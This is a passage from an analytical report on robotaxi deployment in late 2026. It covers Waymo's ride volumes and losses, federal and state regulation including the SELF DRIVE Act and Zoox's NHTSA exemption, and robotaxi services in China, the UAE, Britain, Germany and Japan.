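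On ordinary days, the need for remote staff limits expansion less than one might expect from the number of calls for help. Hubbard found that Waymo's cars in California stopped for assistance 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters of 2026, so the work grows with all miles driven, with or without a passenger. At that rate, a national fleet driving 4 million miles a week makes about two stops a minute, and a fleet five times as large would make about ten. If each stop took a few minutes of a worker's time, a few dozen people on duty could handle the larger fleet's average load. The company needs many more for surges, as San Francisco's power cut showed.

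Lack of airport access limits Waymo's revenue more than it delays launches. Waymo can open in a city before it has permission to serve the airport, but until then it misses out on airport trips, which tend to be longer and more expensive than trips across town. In December 2026 it served six airports, so at least nine of its 15 cities had no Waymo airport rides.

### Rides per car and losses

Waymo's fleet grew faster than its ridership in 2026. In February, 2,500 cars provided about 400,000 paid rides a week, or 23 per car per day. By December, the daily average per car had fallen to about 18. Waymo rounds its weekly totals, but rounding is unlikely to explain the drop, since matching the February rate would have required 640,000 rides a week.

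Cars outside California seem to account for the low figure. Waymo's California cars each gave about 24 rides a day in September, if the fleet estimates are right. The remaining 1,900 or so each gave about 11, or 18 if the national total was 600,000 rides a week. Some of those cars were testing or waiting for a launch, and others served cities where Waymo was still admitting riders gradually.

Low use in the newest cities is probably not due to a lack of interest. Tens of thousands of people had signed up in Denver, San Diego and Tampa before the service opened there, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). At 18 rides a day per car, 50 cars would need about 11 days to give 10,000 people one ride each.

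The California fleet may, however, have spare capacity. Cars there drove 47.9 percent of their miles without a rider between July and September, up from 41.1 percent in the previous quarter. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have outgrown demand, that cars may have been used to prepare for new areas, or that the freeway pause may have left them badly distributed. If the fleet has outgrown demand, building more cars will not always produce more rides.

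Each ride costs more when a car is used less. With its price spread over five years, a $125,000 car costs about $2.90 a ride at 24 rides a day and $6.20 at 11, before electricity, cleaning, insurance and staff. A company therefore has a reason to add cars in a busy city before it starts service in a quiet one, even where both allow the service.

Alphabet reports Waymo's results only as part of Other Bets, a division that includes other businesses. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that Other Bets had revenue of $372 million and an operating loss of $2.05 billion between July and September 2026. If the whole loss were Waymo's, it would be about $315 a ride. But Other Bets' results are a poor guide to Waymo's finances, because the division's revenue rose only 8 percent in a year while Waymo's Californian rides rose 53 percent.

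Waymo can probably sustain losses for some time. The $16 billion it raised from investors in February and the $5 billion loan would together cover the division's entire loss at the current rate for about ten quarters. Expansion into a city that brings in little money still has to compete for those funds with London, Tokyo and the busiest American markets.

### Comparing permissive states with California

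If law were the main limit, Waymo should have launched much faster in permissive states than in California, where it needed approval from two agencies. Google or Waymo had tested cars in some of these cities years earlier, so the table gives the start of the tests that led to the present service. For San Francisco and Los Angeles, the public-service date is when California let Waymo charge for driverless rides.

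| City | Testing began | Driverless tests began | Public service began | Time between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, Arizona | 2016 | 2017 | 2020 | about 3 years |
| Austin, Texas | 2023 | March 2024 | March 2025 | 12 months |
| Atlanta, Georgia | 2024 | by June 2025 | June 2025 | unclear |
| Miami, Florida | 2025 | November 2025 | January 2026 | 2 months |
| Dallas, Houston and San Antonio, Texas | 2025 | winter 2025–26 | February 2026 | about 3 months at most |
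| Nashville, Tennessee | 2025 | February 2026 | April 2026 | 2 months |
| Tampa, Florida | 2025 | summer 2026 | September 2026 | under 2 months |
| San Francisco, California | 2021 | March 2022 | August 2023 | 17 months |
| Los Angeles, California | 2022 | early 2023 | March 2024 | about a year |
| San Diego, California | 2025 | summer 2026 | September 2026 | under 2 months |

The time Waymo took to go from driverless tests to public service depended more on the year of the launch than on the state. It took about as long in Austin as in Los Angeles, although Texas required no separate permit at the time. By 2026 it needed only two or three months, whether or not the state required a separate permit, presumably because it had more experience and more mature software.

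Tampa and San Diego are the closest comparison. Waymo kept to the same schedule in both, although California's last approval for San Diego came only 18 days before the first rides. The permits may therefore have caused little delay in San Diego, but Waymo could also have scheduled its preparations around the date it expected permission.

In February 2026, Electrek listed nine more cities where Waymo planned to open that year. Seven had public rides by mid-September, but Washington and Detroit did not. Washington had no permit for driverless cars, but Michigan law allows them, so the delay in Detroit must have another cause, and winter weather is the obvious candidate.

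Waymo has no service in Charlotte, which is in another state that allows driverless cars, or in Sacramento, where it has had permission since August 2026. Snow does not explain the lack of service in either city. The company may have preferred to use its cars elsewhere.

Tesla's growth in Texas suggests that some of these limits are specific to Waymo. Under the same state law, Tesla's robotaxis drove more miles than Waymo's in Austin for one week in October 2026, although Waymo still drove seven times as many miles as Tesla nationally, according to Lambert (2026) in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*. This comparison covers only one week, and it is unclear whether Tesla expanded as safely as Waymo.

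### Why the comparison cannot isolate the law

Companies tend to launch first in cities that are easy in several ways at once. Phoenix has little snow, wide roads and a permissive state government, while Boston has old, irregular streets, hard winters and a law that requires an operator. A count of launches cannot separate the effect of the law from the effects of weather and streets, and it would exaggerate the law's effect if Waymo would have left Boston until late anyway.

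The table is also biased in the other direction, because it includes only places where Waymo eventually got permission. It shows that California's permits did not always slow a launch by much, but it does not show what happens when a state offers no way to get a permit.

Denver gives a rough idea of how soon a colder city could have Waymo rides after a change in the law. *No-mo drivers* (Metzger, 2026) reports that Waymo had been there for ten months when it announced driverless tests in July 2026. It admitted the first public riders about two months later. A city where Waymo had done no preparation might wait about a year. Chicago could be faster because Waymo has already mapped streets there, provided the company had enough Ojai vehicles to send.

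Legal uncertainty can cause some of the practical shortages. A company has little reason to lease a depot, hire staff or reserve cars for a city that may never let it operate. Faisal reports that after the tied vote in Washington, Waymo said the delay would hold back investment and jobs. Waymo had an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible. If Washington has too few chargers for a large fleet when it issues permits, the earlier refusal will have caused part of that shortage.

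## Whether federal law should override the states

Congress could override the state laws that keep robotaxis out of New York and Boston, but it has never passed a law on the safety of automated cars. The main bill of 2026, the SELF DRIVE Act, got no further than a House subcommittee. It would probably have left New York's hand-on-the-wheel rule in place, while weakening the permits that California uses to supervise Waymo. NHTSA has changed more on its own authority, mostly by making it easier to run vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals.

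### Why Zoox needed an exemption and Waymo did not

The manufacturer certifies that a new car meets the federal vehicle safety standards. NHTSA does not approve the car before it goes on sale, but can check it later. Many of these standards describe equipment for a human driver, such as a brake pedal or a rear-view mirror. A company that leaves the equipment out can apply for a temporary exemption, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year.

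Waymo's current fleet does not need the federal approval that Zoox needs, because Waymo adds its sensors and computers to cars that keep their ordinary controls (Transport Topics, *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*).

Zoox first tried to avoid needing an exemption by certifying that its vehicle met every applicable standard. It answered NHTSA's questions about the certification in November 2022, and the agency opened an audit in March 2023. After inspecting two vehicles, NHTSA told the company in December 2024 that it had found several apparent violations. Zoox then decided to apply for an exemption, which NHTSA announced on 30 July 2026. More than half of the 45 months between Zoox's answers and that announcement had passed before NHTSA reported its inspection findings, so the exemption process explains only part of the delay.

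General Motors had less success with its 2022 request for an exemption for the Origin, a shuttle without a steering wheel or pedals that it had developed for Cruise. NHTSA had still not decided when the company shelved the vehicle in July 2024, citing regulatory uncertainty and the lower cost of using a new Chevrolet Bolt. Cruise had also lost its Californian permits by then, so the lack of an exemption was not the only obstacle to deploying the Origin.

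The cap does not yet restrict Zoox, which had 105 vehicles in July 2026. But Amazon, its owner, hopes eventually to build as many as 10,000 a year, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026), and that is four times the limit. Waymo could not grow as fast as it plans if its cars needed exemptions.

### What Zoox may do

Zoox's exemption runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 and waives parts of eight standards. To grant it, NHTSA (2026) had to find that compliance would keep Zoox from deploying a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that met every standard. ABC News reports a limit of 2,500 vehicles over the two years, but NHTSA announced a limit of 2,500 per year.

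NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the Zoox vehicle's systems outperformed those in a compliant car, but that the agency still wanted to ensure the software drove properly. Zoox must therefore report crashes and inappropriate stops, publish maps of where its vehicles run and keep all its remote operators in the United States, Carrier Management reports. It cannot sell the vehicles to the public. NHTSA will issue "Operational Authorizations", which it can expand as the technology matures. It can also withdraw the exemption if it finds major safety problems.

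This gives NHTSA a kind of staged permitting power over Zoox that it does not have over Waymo, although Waymo runs a far larger fleet. The difference exists because Zoox's vehicles lack pedals and mirrors, not because of any finding about which company's software drives better.

Zoox still needs state and local approval to charge fares. It could first use the exemption in Nevada, where paid rides were possible from 10 August, according to Motor1's *Zoox Can Start Charging For Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis In Las Vegas*.

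### Rewriting standards that assume a driver

NHTSA also plans to make most such exemptions unnecessary. The table compares the standards NHTSA partly waived for Zoox with the revisions listed in its *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*.

| Standard | Subject | Waived in part for Zoox | Revision by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | Controls and displays | no | planned |
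| 102 | Gear shifting | no | proposed |
| 103 and 104 | Windscreen defrosting and wipers | yes | proposed |
| 108 | Lights | yes | planned |
| 110 | Tyre information labels | no | proposed |
| 111 | Mirrors and rear view | yes | planned |
| 126 | Electronic stability control | no | planned |
| 135 | Brakes | yes | proposed |
| 201 and 208 | Sun visors and warning labels | yes | planned |
| 205 | Window glass | yes | none listed |

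The plans cover seven of the eight standards that Zoox cannot fully meet. Unless NHTSA also changes the rule on window glass, Zoox might have to redesign its windows or renew its exemption. The proposal on brake pedals was still pending at the end of July.

These revisions remove equipment requirements, and none sets a test of how well a car drives. NHTSA is also working on the first performance standards for automated driving, which Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) describes as a response to mishaps on the road. The law requires federal standards to be objective. An objective standard is easy to write for brakes, because an engineer can measure stopping distance, but much harder to write for a car's response to a confusing set of traffic cones.

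Morrison expects the first of these standards by the end of the Trump administration, in January 2029. NHTSA is funding a three-year, $5 million consortium of experts to help write them. If the consortium began work in summer 2026, it would finish about six months after that date, so NHTSA would have to use its early results or accept a delay.

### The unexplained status of Tesla's Cybercab

Tesla designed the Cybercab without a steering wheel or pedals, so it faces the same standards as Zoox. Carrier Management reported that by July 2026 Tesla had begun producing the car but had not outlined how it would get federal approval. The question of federal approval applies to the Cybercabs carrying passengers in Texas and Florida, which have no manual controls, but not to those seen in New York, which had them.

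Tesla could certify that the car meets the existing standards, as Zoox first tried to do, or it could apply for an exemption. Federal law also lets established carmakers test vehicles that do not comply, as long as they do not sell those vehicles afterwards, but that provision is a weak basis for a permanent taxi service.

The choice between certifying the car and seeking an exemption affects how fast Tesla can grow. Nevada has approved up to 5,000 Tesla robotaxis in Clark County, twice what an exemption would allow the company to add nationwide in a year. Certification would free Tesla from that cap, but NHTSA could audit the car and disagree that it complies. If Tesla does need an exemption, an interim rule NHTSA announced in July could help by letting the agency cover vehicles built before the exemption takes effect.

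### What the SELF DRIVE Act would require

Representative Bob Latta, a Republican from Ohio, introduced the SELF DRIVE Act on 5 February 2026. The bill (Bill Sponsor, *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, 2026) would require a company to develop a safety case before putting an automated vehicle on the market. The company would have to argue, with evidence, that the system posed no unreasonable risk of accidents, death or injury, and explain how the car obeys local traffic law and responds to pedestrians, school buses and emergency vehicles.

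NHTSA would not have to approve the safety case, and would see it only on request. Smart Cities Dive reported that Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, called this "problematic". NHTSA could still investigate after a crash, but it might not have seen the safety case before then.

The January draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), listed optional items for a safety case, such as how the company checks software updates before release and learns from near misses. Latta's bill left these items out, but it calls for a safety case for each version of the software, which may include some of the same information. Waymo's school-bus fault came from an update, so a stronger bill would have made these items compulsory.

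Another clause would stop federal standards from requiring controls meant only for a human driver, provided that passengers could tell the car to stop safely and then get out. Zoox would gain more from this than from a higher exemption cap. The bill leaves the cap at 2,500, but AlgeriaTech's *A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390* reports that a separate draft by Brett Guthrie, chair of the Energy and Commerce Committee, would raise it to 90,000. The article is not very reliable on details, since it also says exemptions last one year, while Zoox's lasts two.

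The bill would require companies to report serious crashes to a national database and, for five years, their total mileage every quarter. Outsiders could then calculate basic crash rates for Tesla and Zoox. But the bill does not require mileage by city, so outsiders could not compare each fleet with human drivers on the same streets. The database would also leave out incidents in which cars stop and block traffic without crashing. Representative Lori Trahan had asked for data on these incidents after San Francisco's power cut.

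NHTSA could let companies charge passengers for rides in test vehicles that do not meet federal safety standards. The agency could limit the number of vehicles, their mileage or their revenue to prevent a test from becoming a full commercial service.

### How the pre-emption text changed

The January draft would have barred states and cities from regulating any automated vehicle with a safety case on file, though it might have allowed rules for vehicles already in use, according to Smart Cities Dive's summary of an analysis by Adam Raviv of the law firm Sidley. A lawyer quoted in FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* said the draft would cut the states' rules "to tatters". Another clause, bracketed to show it was undecided, would have counted the software as the driver whenever it was engaged.

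Latta dropped that clause from the February bill and reworded the override. Once a company had a safety case, no state or city could prohibit it "in whole or in part" from selling an automated vehicle or introducing one into interstate commerce. States also could not require separate reports of crashes covered by the national database, but they could still ask about stopped cars.

The bill lists subjects that remain with states and cities: traffic laws, vehicle registration, safety and emissions inspections, congestion management, insurance, general consumer protection and environmental law. It does not mention taxi licences or driving licences. Injured people could still sue under common law.

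Robotaxi companies mostly keep their cars, so a ban on selling them would hardly matter. The phrase "introducing" a vehicle "into interstate commerce" matters more. Zoox keeps its vehicles but still needed an exemption, which suggests that existing law applies this phrase to running a fleet. If courts read the bill the same way, a state that forbade driverless service would be prohibiting the vehicles in part, and would have to show that its rule fell under one of the protected subjects.

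### What the bill would do in New York, Washington and California

| State or local rule | Likely result under the February text | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New York's rule on keeping a hand on the wheel | probably survives | It is a traffic law |
| New York City's taxi and for-hire licences | probably survive if they treat all cars alike | They do not prohibit automated vehicles as such |
| Washington's lack of a driverless permit | probably falls | It keeps out a type of vehicle, however well it drives |
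| The fleet cap and mileage tax proposed in Washington | probably survive | They manage congestion |
| California's deployment permit from the DMV | in doubt | It depends on the state's own judgement of safety |

New York's hand-on-the-wheel rule is part of its Vehicle and Traffic Law and governs how people drive. Waymo could argue that the rule effectively bans driverless cars, but under the bill, nothing in the pre-emption text limits state authority over traffic laws. The bracketed January clause would have helped Waymo argue that its cars have a driver, but not that the driver has a hand on the wheel.

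Even if a court struck down that rule, Waymo would still need a licence from the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission. The commission could probably hold robotaxis to the same conditions as other for-hire cars, and defend a limit on their number as a way to manage congestion. A refusal aimed only at driverless cars would be easier to challenge, because the bill does not explicitly protect taxi licensing.

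The bill would do more in Washington, D.C. Federal vehicle law treats the District as a state, and the city, which does not offer a permit, has no traffic law it could defend instead. The bill's effect in Massachusetts and Illinois would be somewhere in between, because a court could treat their requirement for an operator as either a traffic law or a partial ban on the vehicles.

The biggest change might come in California, where the cars already run. The DMV uses deployment permits to decide whether a car is safe enough for the road, and the bill would use a company's own safety case to answer nearly the same question. Without the permits, the department might lose the power it used in November 2026 to keep Waymo off freeways until the company produced evidence of a fix. California could call its order a traffic measure, but the demand for evidence looks much more like vehicle regulation.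 The bill could therefore weaken the most active state regulator without opening the country's largest taxi market.

### One national rule or state control

The best argument for a national rule is that a car's software is the same in every state. Fifty states would waste a lot of effort examining the same system, and many have few engineers who could do it. Honda wants "a single national standard", and Tesla expects the bill to save lives and expand manufacturing, according to Fox News. Hillary Cain of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' group, told the January hearing that national standards would help America compete with other countries.

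The Eno Center for Transportation's *Contextualizing Current Congressional Efforts on Autonomous Vehicles* points out that the industry has grown without a federal law. Differing state rules raise costs, but they have not stopped Waymo from expanding where the law allows it.

Supporters of state control have a stronger objection to the bill's timing. States would lose power as soon as the law was in force and a company had written its safety case, but NHTSA would have until September 2027 to issue a rule on safety cases, and four years from enactment to recommend further standards. For some of that time, a car might carry passengers past roadworks without any state or federal test of whether it could handle them.

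Existing law handles ordinary equipment better. A state generally loses the power to set its own standard for brakes, for example, when a federal standard on the same aspect of performance takes effect. Congress could do the same for automated driving, so that each state safety rule lapsed only when an NHTSA standard replaced it. This would not quickly open New York to autonomous vehicles, but it would eventually give companies a single rule without leaving a gap in safety regulation before then.

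Pre-emption also helped defeat the first attempt at a federal law. In 2017 the House passed an earlier SELF DRIVE Act and a Senate committee approved a companion bill, both unanimously. Senator Dianne Feinstein of California and several other Democrats then opposed the Senate version, partly because it would have overridden state rules once a company filed a safety report with NHTSA. The sponsors clarified that language in December 2018, but the bill never reached the Senate floor. The 2026 bill would again override state rules on the basis of a document that the company writes about itself.

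Cities sometimes support federal rules. In July 2026 San Francisco took its complaints about traffic jams and the power cut to Washington (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*). City leaders backed a bill by Representative Kevin Mullin for national standards to keep automated vehicles from impeding emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). A federal minimum would help cities whose states have done little, and it need not prevent California from setting stricter rules.

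### Driverless lorries and buses in the highway bill

The House dealt with commercial vehicles separately, in a five-year, $580 billion highway bill called the BUILD America 250 Act. A manufacturer would have to show that its vehicle was at least as safe as one with a human driver, a clearer test than the SELF DRIVE Act's "unreasonable risk". A person would have to be on board when the vehicle carried placarded hazardous materials or mainly children. Remote drivers would need to be licensed and based in the United States, and their monitoring time would count towards legal limits on driving hours.

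*House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) says the bill clarifies that existing federal pre-emption on commercial vehicle safety also covers automated vehicles. Jacobin's *Congress Is Trying to Preempt State Robotruck Regulations* (2026) describes the same provision as something the industry has long wanted, because it would block states from setting their own safety standards for driverless lorries and buses. Both may be right, since an old rule has a new effect once the vehicle has no driver for the state to regulate.

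The provisions would not cover ordinary robotaxis. Federal rules for commercial vehicles generally apply to those weighing a little over 10,000 pounds or more, or, for paid transport, those with more than eight seats. Zoox's robotaxi, for example, carries four passengers and has a maximum loaded weight of about 6,600 pounds (3,000 kilograms).

### Where the bills stand

The SELF DRIVE Act passed a House subcommittee by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). An industry group that represents Waymo supported the bill, and unions opposed it. Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat who had written the January draft with Latta, withdrew her sponsorship and voted no, but she still expected a bipartisan law in the end. Members who voted no were mainly concerned about pre-emption and weak reporting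 requirements, and Guthrie agreed that the bill needed more time.

The full Energy and Commerce Committee had not reached agreement by June. It approved a different vehicle safety bill that had no major provisions on automated driving, and its leaders hoped to add the SELF DRIVE Act to the final highway package. The Senate Commerce Committee was reportedly working on its own bill for both cars and lorries.

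The highway bill did better, passing the House transportation committee 62 to 2 on 22 May. The full House never debated or voted on it, despite Peters and colleagues' headline. Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, thought a vote was unlikely after the November election, when fewer than 20 working days would remain.

Bills that have not passed will lapse in January 2027, when a new Congress begins with Democrats in control of the House. *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026) reports that Rick Larsen, who is likely to chair the transportation committee, has said he will not start the highway bill from scratch. Its provisions on lorries therefore have a reasonable chance of returning. The SELF DRIVE Act lacks that advantage, and Latta will probably need Dingell's support again, which puts her in a strong position to demand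 narrower pre-emption and more data.

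## Whether robotaxis have spread faster in other countries

In late 2026, the United States had the largest robotaxi service with a published ride count, although American carmakers tell Congress that they need national rules to compete with China. The United Arab Emirates had more robotaxis per person and was adding them quickly. Chinese companies had fleets about as large as the American ones, but China's regulators had twice stopped issuing permits. Britain, Germany and Japan had national laws for driverless cars but almost no robotaxi service.

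### Paid rides with no safety driver

The table covers services that charge the public and have no safety driver in the car, as far as the figures allow.

| Country | First such service | Cities in late 2026 | Robotaxis | Paid driverless rides a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2020, Phoenix | 15 for Waymo alone | over 4,000 for Waymo alone | about 500,000 for Waymo alone |
| China | 2022, Wuhan and Chongqing | at least 4 | over 4,000, an unknown share with safety staff | not published |
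| United Arab Emirates | 2025, Abu Dhabi | 2 | about 600 for WeRide alone | not published |
| Britain | none known | none known | tests only | none known |
| Germany | none known | none known | tests only | none known |
| Japan | a small shuttle in 2023, no robotaxi known | none known | tests only | none known |

Chinese companies tend to announce distances, fleet sizes and numbers of cities, all of which can include testing. Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the search company Baidu, had reached 30 cities by October 2026 (杨, 2026, *百度Q3财报*), but that number includes London and Hong Kong, where it was still testing. Its cars drove about 34 million kilometres (21 million miles) between July and September, though this figure may include cars with safety drivers. Waymo's cars drive over 50 million miles a quarter without safety drivers.

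FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that Apollo Go had driven more than 240 million kilometres, or about 150 million miles, without a safety driver by the time of Baidu's second-quarter report. Waymo had driven at least 271 million miles by June. The two services were closer in 2025, when Baidu reported 3.1 million fully driverless rides for the third quarter, or about 240,000 a week. 杨's summary of the same quarter in 2026 gives no ride count.

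Fleet size can also be a misleading measure of commercial use. WeRide, based in Guangzhou, had more than 2,300 robotaxis at the end of October 2026, about 600 of them in the Middle East. It earned just over 100 million yuan ($15 million) from robotaxis in the third quarter, more than 90 percent of it abroad, according to 凤凰网's *文远知行第三季度收入增长88%创单季新高，经调整亏损扩大22.1%* (2026). That leaves about 10 million yuan for China, where WeRide says each car averaged 21 rides a day. If each ride brought in 20 yuan, about 260 cars working at that rate would have earned the 10 million. WeRide had about 1,700 robotaxis outside the Middle East, so either most of them were not carrying paying passengers or the company earned very little per ride.

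Pony AI, another Chinese operator, had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and aimed for 3,500 by the end of the year, according to its *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). Its passenger business earned about $18 million in the quarter, or about $70 a day for each car. A Waymo giving 18 rides a day would earn as much by charging $4 a ride. This suggests that a Chinese robotaxi is worth far less to its owner than an American one, though it does not prove that Pony AI's cars stood idle, because fares are much lower in China.

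Relative to population, the United Arab Emirates is ahead. WeRide alone has about 55 robotaxis per million people there, if nearly all of its Middle Eastern cars are in the country. Waymo has about 12 per million people in the United States, and Pony AI and WeRide together have about three per million in China.

### How a company gets permission in China

China's industry, transport and public security ministries issue national guidance, and cities decide which roads to open and which companies may use them. Cities can also pass their own regulations. Wuhan's took effect in March 2025 and Beijing's in April, and Guangzhou was preparing one, according to Caixin's *In Depth* (2025).

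Chinese cities can have an industrial reason to approve robotaxis. Pony AI developed its newest robotaxis with Toyota and two state-owned carmakers, BAIC of Beijing and GAC of Guangzhou. A city that licenses a robotaxi built by its own carmaker supports a local manufacturer as well as a taxi service. American cities seldom have a comparable stake. Many of the people who would profit from a robotaxi in Boston, for example, live in California.

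Permission still comes in stages, which vary by city. Shanghai issued its first licence plates for road tests in March 2018, for a 5.6-kilometre stretch, according to the Shanghai government's *Timeline of city's development of robotaxi industry* (2025). It added "demonstration application" licences in 2019, which let companies carry passengers without charging them, and a driverless version of these in July 2024. It first allowed paid driverless rides in July 2025, under "demonstration operation" licences. Some cars still had a safety worker in the passenger seat, according to the Shanghai government's *Shanghai rolls out commercial robotaxi service* (2025).

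Shanghai took more than seven years to get from its first tests to paid driverless service. By then, Waymo had been charging for driverless rides in San Francisco for almost two years. Newcomers go through similar stages. The carmaker Xpeng received a licence for paid demonstration rides in Guangzhou in October 2026. China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026) describes such rides as the last major test before full commercial approval.

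Shenzhen has gone furthest in opening its streets to robotaxis. The city passed a revised regulation on 25 May 2026, which took effect on 1 July, according to Trivium China's *Shenzhen clears the way for city-wide driverless taxis* (2026). It also sorts its roads into tiers, according to Gasgoo's *Momenta Robotaxi Obtains Shenzhen Road Testing License* (2026). Shenzhen passed the revision while the national government was holding back new permits.

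### Two freezes on Chinese permits

Apollo Go expanded rapidly in Wuhan in the summer of 2024, and taxi and ride-hailing drivers complained that it was taking their income. "Everyone will go hungry," one told Reuters (via the Inquirer). Fortune's *China's gig workers stress over their incomes* (2024) described the same worry.

The complaints slowed the industry across China. Regulators froze approvals for several months from late 2024 to calm the public, according to *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Edge Singapore. Caixin's *Policy Cooling Period Ends as Robotaxis Set for Public Testing* (2025) also attributes the regulators' caution to the dispute over drivers' livelihoods. This is the clearest foreign parallel to the American labour campaigns, although the Chinese drivers had no legislature to lobby.

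The next freeze followed a breakdown in Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026, when around 100 Apollo Go cars stopped on the roads, some on elevated roads, and trapped passengers for up to two hours, Fortune (2026) reported. One passenger said the car's emergency button kept cutting off and the company answered only after more than 20 calls, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). Police said nobody was hurt and blamed a system fault. 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) reports several rear-end collisions and says the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform. That explanation is plausible, but neither Baidu nor the government had confirmed it by late July.

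Unnamed people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that China then stopped issuing permits for driverless cars nationwide, which kept companies from enlarging their fleets, starting tests or entering new cities. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage*. Pony AI and WeRide kept running their existing services.

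The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reports that China had resumed issuing permits in some cities by July, after an industry-wide review. Apollo Go returned to Wuhan in August, but only in outlying districts. In one of them, Caidian, the app accepted orders but users waited a long time for a car, FintecDaily reported.

Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) compares Baidu's breakdown with Waymo's in San Francisco during the power cut of December 2025. Waymo restarted the next day and kept its permits, whereas Baidu lost its largest market for four months. Baidu's competitors also lost the chance to grow, although their cars had not failed. In 2024 Reuters had contrasted China's readiness to approve trials with American regulators' habit of suspending approvals after accidents, but that contrast no longer held by 2026.

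### One transport authority in each Gulf emirate

Dubai and Abu Dhabi each have a single government body that regulates taxis, plans public transport and decides which robotaxi companies may operate. It can invite a company in, agree an area and a timetable with it, and change rules that hinder the service. Dubai's Roads and Transport Authority also has to meet the emirate's target of making a quarter of all trips driverless by 2030.

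WeRide began paid driverless rides in Abu Dhabi through Uber's app in November 2025. Apollo Go and its local partner AutoGo announced an expansion of their driverless fleet there the same month, according to Gasgoo. WeRide's Middle Eastern fleet grew from about 400 cars to about 600 between the end of July and the end of October 2026, according to its *截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). Apollo Go doubled its Dubai fleet in the third quarter.

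The authority's support is only part of the explanation. Local partners pay for the cars and run the depots, while WeRide supplies the software and remote support, so the company can expand without raising much money. The two cities also have wide modern roads and no snow. Taxi drivers in the Emirates, who have the most to lose, have little power to object because most are migrants whose right to stay depends on their work, and the country does not permit trade unions.

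### Laws without services in Britain, Germany and Japan

Germany passed a law in 2021 that allows cars to drive themselves in approved areas under a technical supervisor, who can work remotely. A federal agency approves the vehicle, and state authorities approve the area. The law gave companies a clearer national route to approval than the United States offers more than five years later, but no operator is known to have opened a paid driverless robotaxi service in Germany. The Chinese company Momenta was testing in Munich in July 2026, according to Internet Info Agency's *Momenta Robotaxi Secures Shenzhen Road Testing Permit* (2026).

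Few companies had the mature software and money needed to make use of Germany's law. Volkswagen was relying mainly on the American developer Argo AI, which closed in 2022 when Volkswagen and Ford stopped funding it. Waymo was concentrating on the United States, and Chinese companies went first to markets where they could start sooner. Germany's approval process may also have been too demanding for a small developer, but it is hard to tell how much that mattered when so few companies had a car ready to submit.

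Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires automated cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government planned to bring the whole act into force in the second half of 2027. In June 2025 it said companies could run small commercial pilots under permits from spring 2026. For taxi-like services, these permits need the consent of the local taxi licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London.

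The pilots did not lead to a quick launch. Baidu began London road tests with Uber and the Lyft-owned app Freenow only in July 2026, according to TechNode's *China's Robotaxi enters London for first time* (2026), and planned to carry the public in 2027. Pony AI was testing in Manchester, and says its Zagreb trial, which began in September, was the first in Europe to carry invited passengers in a fully driverless robotaxi. If so, neither Britain nor Germany had reached even that stage by then.

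Japan has allowed fully driverless services since April 2023. Operators need a permit from the prefecture's police authorities, who must ask the local mayor for an opinion. The first service was a slow shuttle on a two-kilometre path in the town of Eiheiji. It stopped for several months after one of its vehicles touched an unattended bicycle in October 2023. Waymo has been driving in Tokyo with the taxi company Nihon Kotsu since 2025, but in December 2026 it carried the public in only 15 cities, all of them American.

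### Drivers, public trust and accident reports abroad

Labour opposition is easier to overcome where drivers are scarce. Japan's taxi companies struggle to replace an ageing workforce, which gives them a reason to work with Waymo rather than fight it. Wuhan had plenty of drivers, many of whom had turned to ride-hailing apps because they could not find other work. They could not form an independent union, but officials took notice of them for fear of unrest.

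Comparable polls are rare. In 2025, YouGov asked people to choose between a driverless and a human-driven taxi, and 9 percent of Americans picked the driverless one, compared with 3 percent of Britons, who had no robotaxis to try. There is no equally good figure for China or the Emirates. According to the headline of a June 2026 article, *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* (王, 2026), people in Wuhan were calling for Apollo Go's return 60 days after its breakdown. This suggests that the breakdown did not turn all of its customers against it, but does not show what the rest of the city thought.

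The largest gap is in accident data. China has no public equivalent of the crash reports and mileage figures that let outsiders check Waymo's record. Baidu describes its safety record as excellent. The AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu, which relies on news reports, lists the Wuhan breakdown and an alleged collision with a pedestrian.

Insurance prices are an indirect measure of the safety of Pony AI's robotaxis. Insuring one of its newest robotaxis costs about 40 percent as much as insuring a taxi with a driver, down from about 50 percent in 2025. The insurer probably expects fewer claims than before, but it might also have accepted a thin margin to win a fast-growing customer. The premium also does not reflect how often cars block a road without hitting anyone, which was the main harm in Wuhan.

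Without crash rates, nobody can say whether China or the Emirates gained safety by expanding quickly or accepted more risk to do so.

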